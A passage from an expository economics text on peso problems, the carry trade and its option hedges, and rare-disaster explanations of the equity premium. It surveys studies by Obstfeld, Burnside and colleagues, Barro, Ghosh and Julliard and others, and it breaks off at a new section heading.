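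Suppose that a currency lost 1 percent a month on average under the old policy and holds steady on average under the new one, with random monthly movements of about 3 percent in either case. The government has adopted the new policy, but traders at first see only a 20 percent chance that it has. They therefore expect the currency to fall by 0.8 percent a month, but on average it holds steady. As they observe each month's exchange rate, they update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, and the logarithm of the odds in favour of the new policy rises by an average of 1² / (2 × 3²), or about 0.056 a month. On a typical path, the odds take about 25 months to become even, and after five years traders still expect a fall of about an eighth of a percent a month.

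These traders use their information as well as anyone could, but exchange rates are so noisy that learning takes years. During that time, their errors tend to be in the same direction.

Learning errors fade without any further event or sudden reversal. In a peso problem, the threat can last indefinitely, and if the event occurs, it causes a large error in the opposite direction. Fading errors alone can't distinguish the two, because the threat in Obstfeld's model also shrinks with time. It helps a lot to know when the policy changed and whether people knew about it. The Federal Reserve announced its new procedure in October 1979, and Lewis cites James Hamilton's estimates that the market knew the current policy with virtual certainty. Doubts about how long the policy would last therefore explain the errors in that episode better than doubts about what it was.

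### Bubbles and secret plans

In a bubble, a price moves away from its fundamentals because people expect it to move further. Obstfeld's exchange-rate equation allows bubbles because an expected fall in the currency weakens it today, by an amount that depends on λ. A bubble can last if its expected size next period is (1 + λ)/λ times its present size. With λ = 5, it must grow by 20 percent a period on average.

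Obstfeld shows that a bubble of this kind does not bias forecasts so long as traders understand it, contrary to what people sometimes assert. Each forecast error is still unpredictable. But the bubble makes the statistical test unreliable, because the variance of the errors grows without limit, by 44 percent a period with λ = 5. The average error in a sample therefore never converges, and a researcher may find strong evidence of bias in unbiased forecasts. Bubbles are an unlikely explanation for the currency data, however, because the variance of forecast errors there does not grow this way.

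A bubble that may burst is harder to rule out. If it has a 10 percent chance of bursting each period, it has to grow by 33 percent in every period it survives to compensate for that risk. If the sample ends before the burst, the forecast errors are one-sided, as in a peso problem where the burst is the event missing from the data.

Robert Flood and Peter Garber first pointed out that such a bubble can look exactly like a reasonable fear of a policy change, and Obstfeld gives an example. Traders know that on a certain date the money supply may jump by an amount μ. In each period before then, there is a probability p that the government drops the plan. With n periods to go, the currency is weaker than the present money supply warrants by

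μ × [(1 − p)λ / (1 + λ)]ⁿ.

Suppose μ = 30 percent, λ = 5 and p = 0.1. The currency is 1.7 percent too weak ten periods before the date, 7.1 percent five periods before, and 22.5 percent one period before. The gap grows by 33 percent a period, the same rate as the bubble. If the government drops the plan, the gap closes immediately.

A researcher who doesn't know about the plan will see a currency that weakens faster and faster, with no change in the money supply, and then suddenly recovers. No test that uses only the exchange rate and the money supply can distinguish this from a bubble. The researcher would need evidence of what traders expected, such as news reports about the plan. Obstfeld thinks there is a strong theoretical case against explosive bubbles, so an apparent bubble more likely means that the researcher has left out something traders knew. That is reasonable, but it also allows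 anyone to explain a strange price by supposing there was a plan that nobody wrote down.

### Events that nobody priced

Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, complains in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that many researchers invoke a "peso problem" to acknowledge extreme events and then leave them out of the analysis. The exceptions are models with Poisson jumps, which are sudden moves that arrive at random at a given average rate, but he thinks these can be calibrated only after the fact. He recalls that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot used to insist that you can fit anything with Poisson jumps.

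Taleb also objects to equating a peso problem with a black swan, the term he made popular. He quotes the economist Andrew Lo, who describes black swans as disasters too infrequent for standard statistics to analyse. Taleb defines a black swan as a consequential event that the observer could not expect or model. The same event can therefore be "a Black Swan for the turkey" and a white one for the butcher. He calls a rare, consequential event a grey swan if it is consistent with the observer's statistics.

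By these definitions, the Mexican devaluation was at most a grey swan for traders in Chicago, who had been marking down the peso for years. Taleb describes "peso problem" as a name for outliers and unexplained behaviour in econometrics, but he leaves out that traders had priced in the risk of a devaluation before it happened.

The data look different depending on whether traders feared the devaluation. If nobody had thought of a devaluation, the price of pesos for delivery in a year would have been $0.08, and the forecast error would have been zero every year until 1976 and then −$0.03. There would have been no run of one-sided errors and no discount to explain. When traders do fear the event, economists can investigate the small errors of the quiet years while the peg still holds. If nobody has priced it, the record and the prices before it happens look the same as they would if the risk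 did not exist.

### How options limit the story

Mandelbrot's complaint is fair when an explanation relies only on the forward rate, because many combinations of probability, loss and value of money fit the same discount. Option prices rule out some of these combinations, since each option insures against a particular part of the loss.

*Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008) uses this to estimate an event missing from its sample. The 2010 revision includes data from the financial crisis. Each month, the carry trade it studies splits one dollar equally among up to 20 currencies, buying forward those at a discount to the dollar and selling forward those at a premium.

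From February 1976 to July 2009, the carry trade earned an average of 4.8 percent a year with a standard deviation of 5.3 percent. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.91, against 0.37 for US shares. It had no great crash, and its worst monthly loss was 8.9 percent, in March 1991. During the financial crisis, it lost 10.7 percent from peak to trough, while US shares lost 51.6 percent.

An ordinary risk premium does not seem to explain the profit. Burnside and colleagues compared the payoffs with consumption growth, share returns, measures of market volatility and many other indicators of risk, and found no statistically significant relation with any of them. A standard model of share returns by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, which uses three risk factors, predicts an average payoff of 0.15 percent a year. Burnside and colleagues infer from this failure that no peso event occurred in the sample, since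 an event in the data should have brought the risk-adjusted payoff to about zero. That inference depends on how well they measured risk, and they acknowledge that an undiscovered model of a different mathematical form might explain the payoffs.

Their next step was to insure the trade. An investor who buys a currency forward also buys a put option, the right to sell the currency at a set price. One who sells a currency forward buys a call option, the right to buy it at a set price. If the currency moves far in the wrong direction, the option covers the loss beyond that price. The hedged investor's maximum loss is small and known in advance from option prices.

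The main options data came from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and cover six currencies from February 1987 to April 2009. The options expired in one month and had strike prices close to the current exchange rate. For these currencies and years, the plain carry trade earned an average of 3.0 percent a year and the hedged one 1.6 percent. The difference is not statistically significant.

### Solving for a state that nobody observed

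Neither trade requires any money at the start. The payoffs of each must therefore average zero once each state is weighted by its probability and by the stochastic discount factor. Let p be the monthly probability of the unseen state. Let M be the average discount factor in ordinary months and M′ its value in the unseen state. Then

(1 − p)Mz + pM′z′ = 0 for the plain trade, and

(1 − p)Mh + pM′h′ = 0 for the hedged trade.

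Here z and h are the average payoffs in ordinary months, and z′ and h′ are the payoffs in the unseen state. The equations assume that within ordinary months the payoffs are unrelated to the discount factor, as the failed search for risk factors suggests.

The averages z and h come from the sample, and h′ comes from option prices. The second equation can be solved for pM′ and the result put into the first, which removes both the probability and the discount factor:

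z′ = h′ × z / h.

In monthly figures, z is 0.25 percent, h is 0.13 percent and h′ is −1.05 percent. The loss on the plain trade in the unseen state is therefore about 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points. A loss of that size is fairly ordinary for a bad month, at about one and a quarter standard deviations below the average.

If the unseen event were a 20 percent crash, insurance would have used up nearly all the profit, and by the same formula the hedged trade should have earned only about 0.013 percent a month, but it earned ten times that. Option prices therefore rule out some unseen events that the forward rate alone would allow, and this is the best reply to the charge that a peso problem can explain anything.

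Since the loss is moderate, the explanation has to come from the discount factor. The first equation gives

M′/M = (1 − p)z / (p × −z′).

This does require a probability, and Burnside and colleagues took 1.4 percent a year from work by Robert Barro and others on collapses in consumption. The ratio is then 106, with a standard error of 38, which means that investors would value a dollar in the unseen state about a hundred times as highly as in an ordinary month. In the version published in 2011, Burnside and colleagues also describe the event as one with a high discount factor rather than very large losses.

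For the ratio to be 106, a person's consumption would have to drop by about 69 percent if γ = 4, or about 37 percent if γ = 10. The ratio depends heavily on the assumed probability. It would be about 14 if the probability were 10 percent a year instead of 1.4 percent.

These estimates also make the carry trade an unusual peso problem. If the event occurred as often as its assumed probability implies, it would lower the average payoff by only about 0.03 percentage points a year, so the average return in the sample is almost exactly right. But researchers who rely on the sample will misjudge the risk, because it does not include the month in which even a small loss would hurt investors badly. Nearly all of the profit is a risk premium, which counts as a peso problem only in Cochrane's broad sense.

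### How far to trust the estimate

Other data give fairly similar estimates of the loss. J.P. Morgan prices, which start in 1995, give a loss of 3.3 percent for six currencies and 3.8 percent for ten. Allowing the hedged payoffs to vary with the Fama-French risk factors changes the first estimate to 2.2 percent.

One objection is that people buy options against currency moves much larger than 2 percent. Burnside and colleagues reply by allowing many unseen states instead of one. If losses are worst in the states where money is scarcest, the average loss across the unseen states is at most 2 percent. Some losses may be far larger, but those must be improbable even among the unseen states.

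The paper also reports that the hedged trade has no statistically significant profit left after adjustment for risk, and presents this as evidence that hedging removes the peso problem. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the hedged trade earns only about half as much as the plain trade, which leaves less profit to detect. Its payoffs are also significantly related to share returns, unlike those of the plain trade, so the Fama-French model can attribute more of its profit to risk.

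The most serious difficulty, which Burnside and colleagues raise themselves, is that their method has two equations and two unknowns, so it will always produce some loss and some discount factor that fit the average payoffs. They write that a sceptical reader may conclude that they have documented a puzzle "without providing a credible resolution".

To answer this, they needed another market, as Obstfeld had recommended. They applied the same method to US shares bought with borrowed money, with and without put options on a share index. Here the hedge was expensive, turning an average gain of 6.9 percent a year into a loss of 4.8 percent. The unseen state now brings a loss of about 19 percent in a month, and the discount factor is 82 times its ordinary value. That ratio is not significantly different from the 106 estimated for currencies, and the comparison does not depend on the assumed probability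 p, because changing p scales both ratios by the same factor. The agreement is encouraging because the method does not guarantee it. But with a standard error of 38, the currency estimate would also have agreed with a ratio of 40 or 170.

Other studies of currency options also suggest that the risk of a great crash is not the main reason the carry trade is profitable. Jakub Jurek hedged the trade with options that pay only after a larger move, leaving moderate losses uninsured. Burnside and colleagues report his finding that the hedged trade still made a highly significant profit. It should not have done so if the profit were mainly payment for the risk of a collapse. David Bates had earlier found no evidence of an unseen event with a very large loss in options on the German mark and the yen from 1984 to 1992. If disasters explain the carry trade, as in Farhi and Gabaix's model, it is probably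 more because money is worth more to investors in a crisis than because the currency falls so far.

None of the option studies rules out mispricing. If traders consistently undervalued high-interest currencies, both the unhedged and the hedged trade would make money, and the error would appear in the equations as a very high discount factor. Shares imply a similar discount factor, which makes mispricing less likely, but similar errors in both markets could also produce that match.

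### When the feared change did come

An anomaly caused by missing events should shrink in data where the feared event did occur, which allows a test that does not depend on option prices. The European Monetary System provided such data, because its member governments held their exchange rates within agreed bands but sometimes realigned them, usually by devaluing the weaker currencies.

Flood and Rose (1994), in *Fixes*, found that a large part of the forward discount puzzle vanishes under these fixed rates. There had been many realignments, so they could also measure the peso problem instead of guessing at it. The result is what we would expect if missing events cause some of the puzzle. But fixed and floating currencies differ in other ways. Risk premia may vary less when a government limits how far a currency can move, so the result doesn't show that missing events explain the puzzle for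 floating currencies.

The American interest rates of 1979 to 1982 allow a different check, since the change that traders feared eventually happened. Lewis first estimated the probability of a policy switch within one month and within two months separately. Her one-month estimates were below zero and her two-month estimates were above one, which is impossible for probabilities, though the estimates were very imprecise. She then assumed that once the Federal Reserve switched, it would not switch back within the two months. If q is the probability of a switch within one month, the probability within two is then q(2 − q). With this restriction, she estimated a probability of 26 to 29 percent for one month and 45 to 50 percent for two.

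When Lewis let the probability vary from week to week, it ranged from about 4 percent in spring 1980 to 48 percent in summer 1981, when interest rates reached record levels and political pressure on the Federal Reserve was strong. It was also higher on average in late 1981 and 1982, shortly before the switch. This timing supports the peso problem explanation, because a general tendency to forecast badly would not obviously follow political events.

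The level of the estimates is harder to accept. If the chance of a switch had been 26 percent every month, the new policy would have had only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of lasting the 35 months it did. Even at 10 percent a month, which is close to the lower limit of Lewis's statistical uncertainty, the chance is about 1 in 40. A probability that was low for most of the period would make the policy's survival less surprising, but would also explain less of the average error. Either traders exaggerated the risk, or some of the errors that the model attributes to fear of a switch had another cause. Any proposed peso problem can be checked in the same way, by comparing how long the event stayed away with how long it should have, given the probability needed to explain the errors.

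## Rare disasters as an explanation of the equity premium

American shares have long returned several percentage points more per year than short-term government debt. One explanation is that shareholders fear an economic collapse, which would destroy much of their wealth just when they most needed it. Economists often call this explanation a peso problem, although only a small part of it depends on disasters missing from the data.

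### More return than ordinary risk can justify

The equity premium is the average return on shares minus the return on short-term safe debt. Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, measured it for the United States from 1889 to 1978. After inflation, the Standard and Poor's share index returned an average of 6.98 percent a year and short-term debt 0.80 percent, a premium of 6.18 percent. The premium varied from 0.2 percent a year in 1929–1938 to 18.3 percent in 1949–1958, so the ninety-year average has a standard error of 1.76 percentage points. Two standard errors below the average, the premium would still be about 2.7 percent.

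Shares are riskier than Treasury bills, so investors should demand a premium for holding them. To work out how large, Mehra and Prescott looked at consumption per person, because a dollar is worth most to people when they are consuming least. Consumption grew by an average of 1.83 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 3.57 percentage points.

A share whose dividends rise and fall in step with consumption loses 3.6 percent in a typical bad year, when consumption is 3.6 percent lower than expected. A dollar is then worth about 14 percent more to someone with γ = 4, so the loss times the extra value of a dollar is about 0.5 percent. A typical good year gives the same product, since both signs change. The premium for ordinary risk is the average of these products, γσ², where σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth.

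A higher γ would raise the premium, but in this model it would also raise interest rates. People with a high γ dislike uneven consumption over time as much as they dislike risk, so in a growing economy they want to borrow against their higher future income. Interest rates rise until they no longer want to borrow. With γ = 10, the premium would be only 1.3 percent, while the safe rate would be over 11 percent. Mehra and Prescott allowed any γ up to 10 but required a safe rate between zero and 4 percent, which limits γ to about 2.5. The largest premium they could produce under these limits was 0.35 percent. Changing the average growth rate or the length of a period made almost no difference.

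### Rietz adds a crash

Mehra and Prescott's model has good years and poor years, with growth equally far above and below the average. Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a third kind of year, a crash, which has a small chance of following any normal year but never happens twice in a row. Growth then returns to normal, but from a lower level, so the loss is permanent.

Rietz chose the other parameters so that the mean, variance and serial correlation of consumption growth still matched the American data. Two economies can therefore have the same standard deviation of consumption growth but very different equity premiums. This happens because the value of a dollar rises much faster than consumption falls. With γ = 4, a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much after a 10 percent fall in consumption and 16 times as much after a 50 percent fall.

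Rietz tried crashes of three sizes. The table gives one combination for each that comes close to the American averages.

| Size of the crash | Probability per year | γ | Safe return | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output falls by a quarter | 1.4% | 8.85 | 0.84% | 6.49% |
| Output halves | 0.3% | 5.30 | 0.89% | 6.15% |
| Output almost vanishes | 0.01% | 1.59 | 0.86% | 6.17% |

He compared the first two with the Great Depression. American industrial production fell by almost half between 1929 and 1932, to 52 percent of its earlier level, but consumption per person fell only to 78 percent. Consumption is the better guide because it determines how much people need an extra dollar. Explaining the premium with a crash of that size requires a γ of almost 9, while financial economists usually put γ between 2 and 5. Rietz's explanation therefore requires a real chance of a crash worse than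 the Depression, and the American record has no example of one. According to *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua 2011), Mehra and Prescott replied in 1988 that nobody should take the idea seriously without more historical evidence.

### Sixty contractions in thirty-five countries

In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) looked for that evidence in other countries. He used the historian Angus Maddison's figures for gross domestic product (GDP) per person in 20 mostly rich countries, plus eight in Latin America and seven in Asia. He added up consecutive years of decline and counted every total fall of 15 percent or more in the twentieth century, so five years of wartime decline count as one event.

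He left out five slumps that followed the world wars. For example, American GDP per person fell by 28 percent from 1944 to 1947 as the government cut military spending, but consumer spending did not fall.

That left 60 events in 35 countries over 100 years, or a rate of 1.7 percent a year for each country. The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent. Twenty-four were at least 30 percent, and ten of those were at least 45 percent. The two largest were in Germany and Greece, around the Second World War. The only American event was the Great Depression, with a fall of 31 percent.

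Pooling the countries' data adds the large disasters that the American record lacks, but it assumes that every country faces the same risk. The American record is compatible with this assumption, because a country with a risk of 1.7 percent a year has about a 49 percent chance of having at most one disaster in a century. The record is also compatible with a much lower risk.

However, 47 of the 60 events belong to the two world wars and the Great Depression, so the events are not independent evidence. Barro notes that one could instead count three global shocks in a century, or a probability of 3 percent a year. An estimate based on three shocks is much less certain than one based on 60.

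### From a disaster to a premium

Suppose a disaster reduces everyone's consumption by a fraction b and the value of shares by the same fraction, while bills keep their value. Let x be the extra return on shares in a year without a disaster. Investors will hold both assets only if the extra return in quiet years makes up for the loss in a disaster, with each weighted by its probability and by the value of a dollar at the time. When p is small, this requires

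x = p·b·(1 − b)^(−γ).

A researcher with a disaster-free sample would observe x. The true premium is lower, because disasters cost shareholders p·b a year on average:

true premium = x − p·b = p·b·[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1].

Adding the premium for ordinary risk and allowing for disasters of different sizes gives

premium ≈ γσ² + p·E[b((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)],

where E stands for the average over possible sizes. Barro and Ursua give the formula in this form. Barro's equation from 2006 looks different, but it reduces to the same thing if bills never default.

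With p = 1.7 percent, b = 40 percent and γ = 4, a dollar is worth 7.7 times as much in a disaster as in a normal year. The disaster term is 0.017 × 0.4 × (7.7 − 1), or about 4.6 percentage points. Ordinary risk adds only 0.16 points if σ is 2 percent, Barro's figure for years without disasters.

Barro's 60 contractions average 29 percent, but large disasters raise the premium much more than small ones. With γ = 4, the contractions together give the same premium as if every one had been about 42 percent, so a size of 40 percent is not too high. The ten largest account for roughly 85 percent of the disaster term, so the result depends heavily on a few wartime collapses.

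### Fear of disasters and luck in avoiding them

Rietz wrote that shareholders had been compensated "for the crashes that happened not to occur". This description conflates two effects of a rare disaster.

First, fear of disasters raises the true premium, by 4.57 points in the example. Shareholders earn that extra return on average even over a period with as many disasters as the odds imply. Second, a sample without disasters overstates the true premium because it leaves out the losses. The overstatement is p·b, or 0.68 points, so the researcher would observe a premium of 5.25 points, not counting compensation for ordinary risk. Only this second effect is a peso problem in the narrow sense.

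If investors were risk-neutral, the true premium would be zero, but the premium measured in the disaster-free sample would still be 0.68 points, all of it due to luck. The more investors dislike risk, the smaller the share of the observed premium that is due to luck. That share equals one divided by the value of a dollar in the disaster relative to a normal year. It is 1/7.7, or 13 percent, in the example, and was about two thirds for the imaginary peso traders with γ = 4, whose consumption fell much less.

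Luck explains even less of the premium that Mehra and Prescott measured, because their sample includes the Great Depression. A 1.7 percent annual chance of disaster implies about one and a half disasters in ninety years, and the United States had one. Another half of an average disaster, spread over ninety years, would have lowered the measured premium by less than 0.2 percentage points a year.

### Barro's calibration

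The example treats bills as perfectly safe, but governments often repay debt in money that has lost much of its value. During the Great Depression, shares in the countries with data lost an average of 15.3 percent a year after inflation, while bills gained 7.5 percent. During the Second World War, shares lost 13.5 percent and bills 18.0 percent a year. Barro judged that bills had partly defaulted in 25 of the 60 events, usually through inflation, so he assumed a 40 percent chance that bills lose as much as shares in a disaster. Shares do no worse than bills in those disasters, so the disaster term shrinks by 40 percent, from 4.6 points to 2.7 in the example.

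With the actual distribution of disaster sizes, Barro's model gives a premium of 3.6 points for γ = 4. Real companies also borrow, which makes their shares riskier. If their debt is half as large as their equity, about the American ratio, the premium is 5.4 points. The average premium in seven large rich countries was about 7 points, so the model explains most of it. But the model's premium falls to 2.4 points with γ = 3, and rises to 7.8 with γ = 4 and a disaster probability of 2.5 percent.

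Disasters also help explain why safe interest rates have been so low. When people fear a collapse, they want to save more and accept a lower return on assets that might survive it. In Barro's model, adding disasters lowers the expected return on bills from 12.7 to 3.5 percent. That is still above the historical average, but assuming that people are less impatient would lower it further without changing the premium.

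Barro also calculated that a sample without disasters would raise the observed premium by about 0.4 percentage points, which he called a moderate effect. This is less than the 0.68 points in the example, mainly because his average disaster is smaller and bills share some of the losses.

A disaster raises the premium only if shares lose more than bills do. *Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (Barro 2005), an earlier version of the same work, includes a second kind of disaster that destroys everything, such as an all-out nuclear war. If its probability is 1 percent a year, both shares and bills must return about 1 percent more in the years when the world survives. The equity premium is the difference between the two returns, so it does not change and contains no information about this risk.

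### Longer records

Maddison's data were weakest during crises, when he sometimes filled gaps by interpolating between earlier and later years or by borrowing figures from other countries. He also had no series for consumption. Barro and Ursua built new series for consumption in 28 countries and GDP in 40, many starting in the nineteenth century. Later additions include Russia, where consumption per person fell by 71 percent during the First World War, the revolution and the civil war.

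Consumption can fall sharply when GDP does not. British consumption per person fell by 17 percent in each world war, but GDP did not fall comparably, because wartime governments keep output up by buying weapons.

With a threshold of 10 percent instead of 15, the new data contain 125 disasters in consumption and 183 in GDP. The average fall is 21 or 22 percent, and the yearly probability is 3.6 percent for consumption and 3.7 percent for GDP. These probabilities are twice Barro's earlier figure, but they don't double the premium, because the additional disasters are mostly small. With γ = 4, a fall of 40 percent adds about fifty times as much to the premium as a fall of 10 percent. With a γ of about 3.5, Barro and Ursua could match a premium of 5 points, roughly the historical figure after removing the effect of company debt.

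In 2011, Barro and Tao Jin replaced the list of past disasters with a smooth curve, a power law. If z is normal consumption divided by consumption in the disaster, the density of large disasters is proportional to z^(−(α+1)). A smaller α makes extreme disasters more common. A dollar in the disaster is worth z^γ times as much as usual, and the average of z^γ is finite only if γ is less than α. Barro and Jin estimated α at about 4 and needed a γ of only about 3 to explain the premium. Their curve allows for disasters larger than any on the list, which may be reasonable, because a country that suffers near-total destruction is unlikely to leave good statistics. Part of the premium therefore comes from events that nobody has observed.

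*Rare Events and Long-Run Risks*, a later study by Barro and Jin, gives a less favourable answer. It uses consumption data for 42 economies from 1851 to 2012 and lets disasters unfold over several years, followed by a recovery. On average, countries regained 44 percent of what they had lost. Because investors fear temporary losses less than permanent ones, the γ needed to match the premium rises to 6.4. Adding slow changes in long-run growth and volatility to the model lowers it to 5.9, which Barro and Jin acknowledge may still be too high. With those slow changes but no disasters, the model would need a γ of 18.

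In the same estimates, disasters cluster strongly across countries. A country in normal times has a 0.66 percent chance of entering a disaster in a given year if the rest of the world is calm, and a 36 percent chance if there is a world disaster.

### When the risk rises and falls

Share prices move far more than a constant risk of disaster can explain. If the probability of disaster, p, never changes, the price of a share stays at a fixed multiple of its dividends, and returns vary only as much as consumption does. In a period without disasters, Barro's model gives annual returns a standard deviation of 2 percent. In the G7 countries, it was about 23 percent from 1954 to 2004.

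Barro suggested that the probability of disaster changes over time. Oddly, in his model, a permanent rise in this probability from 1.7 to 2.5 percent raises share prices from 19.6 to 37.0 times earnings. People respond to the danger by saving more, and their extra demand for assets outweighs their dislike of risky ones.

This happens because γ in the model measures both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to shift spending from one year to another. Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil developed a description of preferences that separates the two. If people dislike risk but are fairly willing to shift spending, a higher risk of disaster lowers share prices. With γ = 4, disasters of 40 percent and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (the usual measure of that willingness) of 2, Barro and Ursua's formula gives a price of about 36 times dividends when p is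 1.7 percent and 30 times when p is 2.5 percent. The rise in p alone lowers prices by about 15 percent, without any disaster or change in current dividends.

Xavier Gabaix and Jessica Wachter built models in which the probability of disaster changes over time, and Gabaix also lets the expected severity change. When the danger is high, share prices are low and the premium is large. In the 40 percent example, the premium for disasters rises from 2.7 points when p is 1 percent to 6.7 points when p is 2.5 percent. Low prices relative to dividends therefore tend to be followed by high returns, as they are in the data.

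Barro and Ursua report that Gabaix's model also helps explain why corporate bonds pay so much more than government bonds even though companies rarely default. Companies tend to default in the worst times, when investors most need the money. The same reasoning explains the high price of options that pay only if the stock market collapses.

The rare-disaster explanation would be more convincing if economists could observe the probability of disaster directly. Because they can't, they can explain any movement in share prices by supposing that people became more or less afraid. Wars provide some outside evidence. Most economic models predict that heavy government spending in a war will raise real interest rates, but in the United States they usually fell. Barro estimates that the expected real rate was 6.3 percent in 1860 and −6.6 percent in 1864, during the Civil War, and that it was also negative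 for most of the Second World War. We would expect this if wars made people more afraid of a disaster. But the estimates depend on how much inflation people expected, which is hard to know for the 1860s, and the Vietnam War does not fit the pattern.

Henk Berkman, Ben Jacobsen and John Lee measured disaster risk by counting international political crises and rating their severity, without using any prices. Barro and Ursua report that this measure is related to share returns and volatility as the theory predicts. It probably captures the risk of war better than the risk of a depression.

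Models that keep disaster probabilities constant still understate the volatility of share returns. In Barro and Jin's model, these returns have a standard deviation of 9.6 percent, compared with 24.5 percent in their data. They think this is mainly because they left out changes in disaster risk. Including them would have made an already difficult calculation far harder.

### Payments in the distant future

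The calculations so far concern returns over a year or so. Lu and Stachurski (2026) show in *Rare States and Long-Run Pricing* that rare disasters can dominate the price of a payment many years away, even if the economy seldom enters a disaster and always recovers eventually.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose γ = 4 and people discount each year of waiting by 3 percent. In normal times, consumption grows by 2.5 percent a year, so a safe payment loses about 12 percent of its present value for each year of delay. In a disaster, consumption falls by 8 percent a year, and the disaster has a one in four chance of ending each year. These figures are close to Barro and Jin's estimates of the first-year fall and the average duration.

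Each extra year of disaster makes a dollar about 40 percent more valuable. After the discount for waiting and the one in four chance that the disaster ends, the part of the price that comes from a continuing disaster grows by about 1.6 percent for each extra year until the payment, while the part that comes from uninterrupted normal times shrinks by 12 percent. If the payment is far enough away, the disaster part must therefore be larger, however unlikely the disaster is.

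Lu and Stachurski call the point where this happens the crossover maturity. It increases only with the logarithm of the disasters' rarity, so in the example, making disasters ten times rarer would delay it by only about 16 years. In their own illustration, which uses realistic frequencies and durations, the disaster component makes up roughly 95 percent of the price of a fixed real payment due in 25 years, even though the economy starts in normal times.

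This result assumes the probabilities are known, so it adds no evidence that disasters are likely enough to explain the equity premium. It does show that a researcher who sees no disasters in a sample and sets their probability to zero may price a payment due next year almost correctly, but can make a very large error in pricing one due in 25 years.

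## Objections to the rare-disaster explanation and the replies

### Crashes worse than the Depression

With a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 5.3, Rietz needed a 0.3 percent chance each year that output would halve, and no such fall appears in the American record. According to Barro and Ursua, Mehra and Prescott objected in 1988 that the idea lacked historical evidence and asked its supporters to identify the possible events and measure their probabilities over time.

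The ten falls of at least 45 percent on Barro's international list largely meet that request. The list covers 35 countries over a century, or 3,500 country-years, so ten falls give a rate of 0.29 percent a year, almost exactly what Rietz had assumed. Later datasets include equally severe falls in consumption, such as 64 percent in Japan by 1945 and 58 percent in Russia during the Second World War.

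Whether Americans should have feared the same things is less clear. *Disasters implied by equity index options* (Backus, Chernov and Martin, 2009) reports that Francis Longstaff and Monika Piazzesi could explain only about half of the premium with disasters like those in American history. Barro and Ursua reply that relying on the United States puts far too much emphasis on a mostly tranquil history. They have a point, since nobody in 1900 knew that American cities would escape destruction over the next century. But an investor in New York could reasonably have thought an invasion less likely there than in Greece. The premium for disasters is proportional to their probability, so if Americans faced half the average risk, disasters would explain only half as much of the premium.

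### Giving the bad years more weight

Ghosh and Julliard (2012) begin the abstract of *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* with "Probably not". They try to give the disaster explanation a fair chance by correcting for data in which disasters occurred less often than their true probability implies.

Researchers who estimate γ usually weight every year in the sample equally, which makes the estimate too high if the sample has too few disasters. Ghosh and Julliard use a method called empirical likelihood, which lets the weights vary. For each value of γ, they look for weights that make the extra return on shares, multiplied by the value of a dollar in the same year, average zero, as the theory requires. Many sets of weights do this, so they choose the set closest to equal weights.

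Suppose that in nine years out of ten, shares return 10 points more than bills and consumption is steady. In the tenth year, they return 30 points less and consumption falls by 10 percent. With risk aversion of γ = 4, a dollar in the bad year is worth 1.52 times as much as usual. Weighting all ten years equally gives an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1.52 × 30, or 4.4 points, which is more than the risk justifies. The average drops to zero if the bad year gets a weight of 18 percent instead of 10.

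Over ten years, that difference could easily be luck. If the true frequency of bad years were 18 percent, the chance of seeing at most one in a decade would be 44 percent, but the chance of seeing at most ten in a century would be only about 2 percent. Ghosh and Julliard reject a value of γ when it requires weights this hard to reconcile with the sample.

For American data from 1929 to 2009, Ghosh and Julliard's best estimate of γ is 28.5, and they put the probability that γ is 10 or less at under 2 percent. Data from 1890 onwards give an estimate of 49, and data from Britain and seven other rich countries also give high estimates. Ghosh and Julliard checked the method on artificial samples from Barro's model and found that a true γ below 10 would produce estimates as high as theirs less than 5 percent of the time.

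They also asked how likely the equity premium puzzle would be if the new weights were correct. With γ set at 10, they drew 10,000 artificial histories from the reweighted years. The unexplained part of the premium was 5.9 points in the actual data for 1929 to 2009, and it was at least that large in only 2.2 percent of the artificial histories. They conclude that anyone who accepts the disaster explanation should also believe that "the puzzle itself is a rare event".

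This result is stronger evidence against luck than against fear. The new weights lower the average real return on shares from about 8 percent to about 4, so American shareholders earned roughly twice what they should have expected. In Barro's model, however, luck adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the premium. The result is also not independent of the high estimates of γ, because weights far from equal necessarily make the actual history look unlikely.

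Ghosh and Julliard also found that giving crashes more weight makes it harder for the theory to explain why some kinds of share earn more than others. The theory attributes this to differences in consumption risk, but nearly all shares fall together in a crash, so the extra weight makes them look more alike in risk while their average returns still differ. In a test on ten portfolios that group shares by recent performance, the variance of risk relative to the variance of returns shrank by about 75 percent, and the proportion of the return differences that the theory could explain fell from 79 percent to almost nothing. Even the 79 percent overstates the theory's success, since it required a larger reward for risk than the theory allows. For ten industry portfolios, the relative variance shrank by only 22 percent. Disasters could explain the differences in returns only if some companies suffered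 much more than others in a disaster, and the American record has too few disasters to show whether they do.

Reweighting can make the Great Depression count for more, but it can't add a year in which American consumption halved. Ghosh and Julliard therefore replaced the Depression in the American data in turn with each of 58 disasters from an international list. The estimate of γ never fell below 10, and the median was about 41.

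They then put all 58 disasters into one sample and varied how often disasters began. At Barro's rate of 1.7 percent a year, γ had to be in the mid-twenties. A γ of 10 required a new disaster about every 10 years, and a γ of 4 required one every 6.6 years. But when they treated each disaster as if it happened within a single year, as Barro had done, a γ of about 4 was enough at a rate of 1.7 percent. The disagreement with Barro is therefore almost entirely about how quickly each disaster unfolds.

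### Collapses that take years and partly reverse

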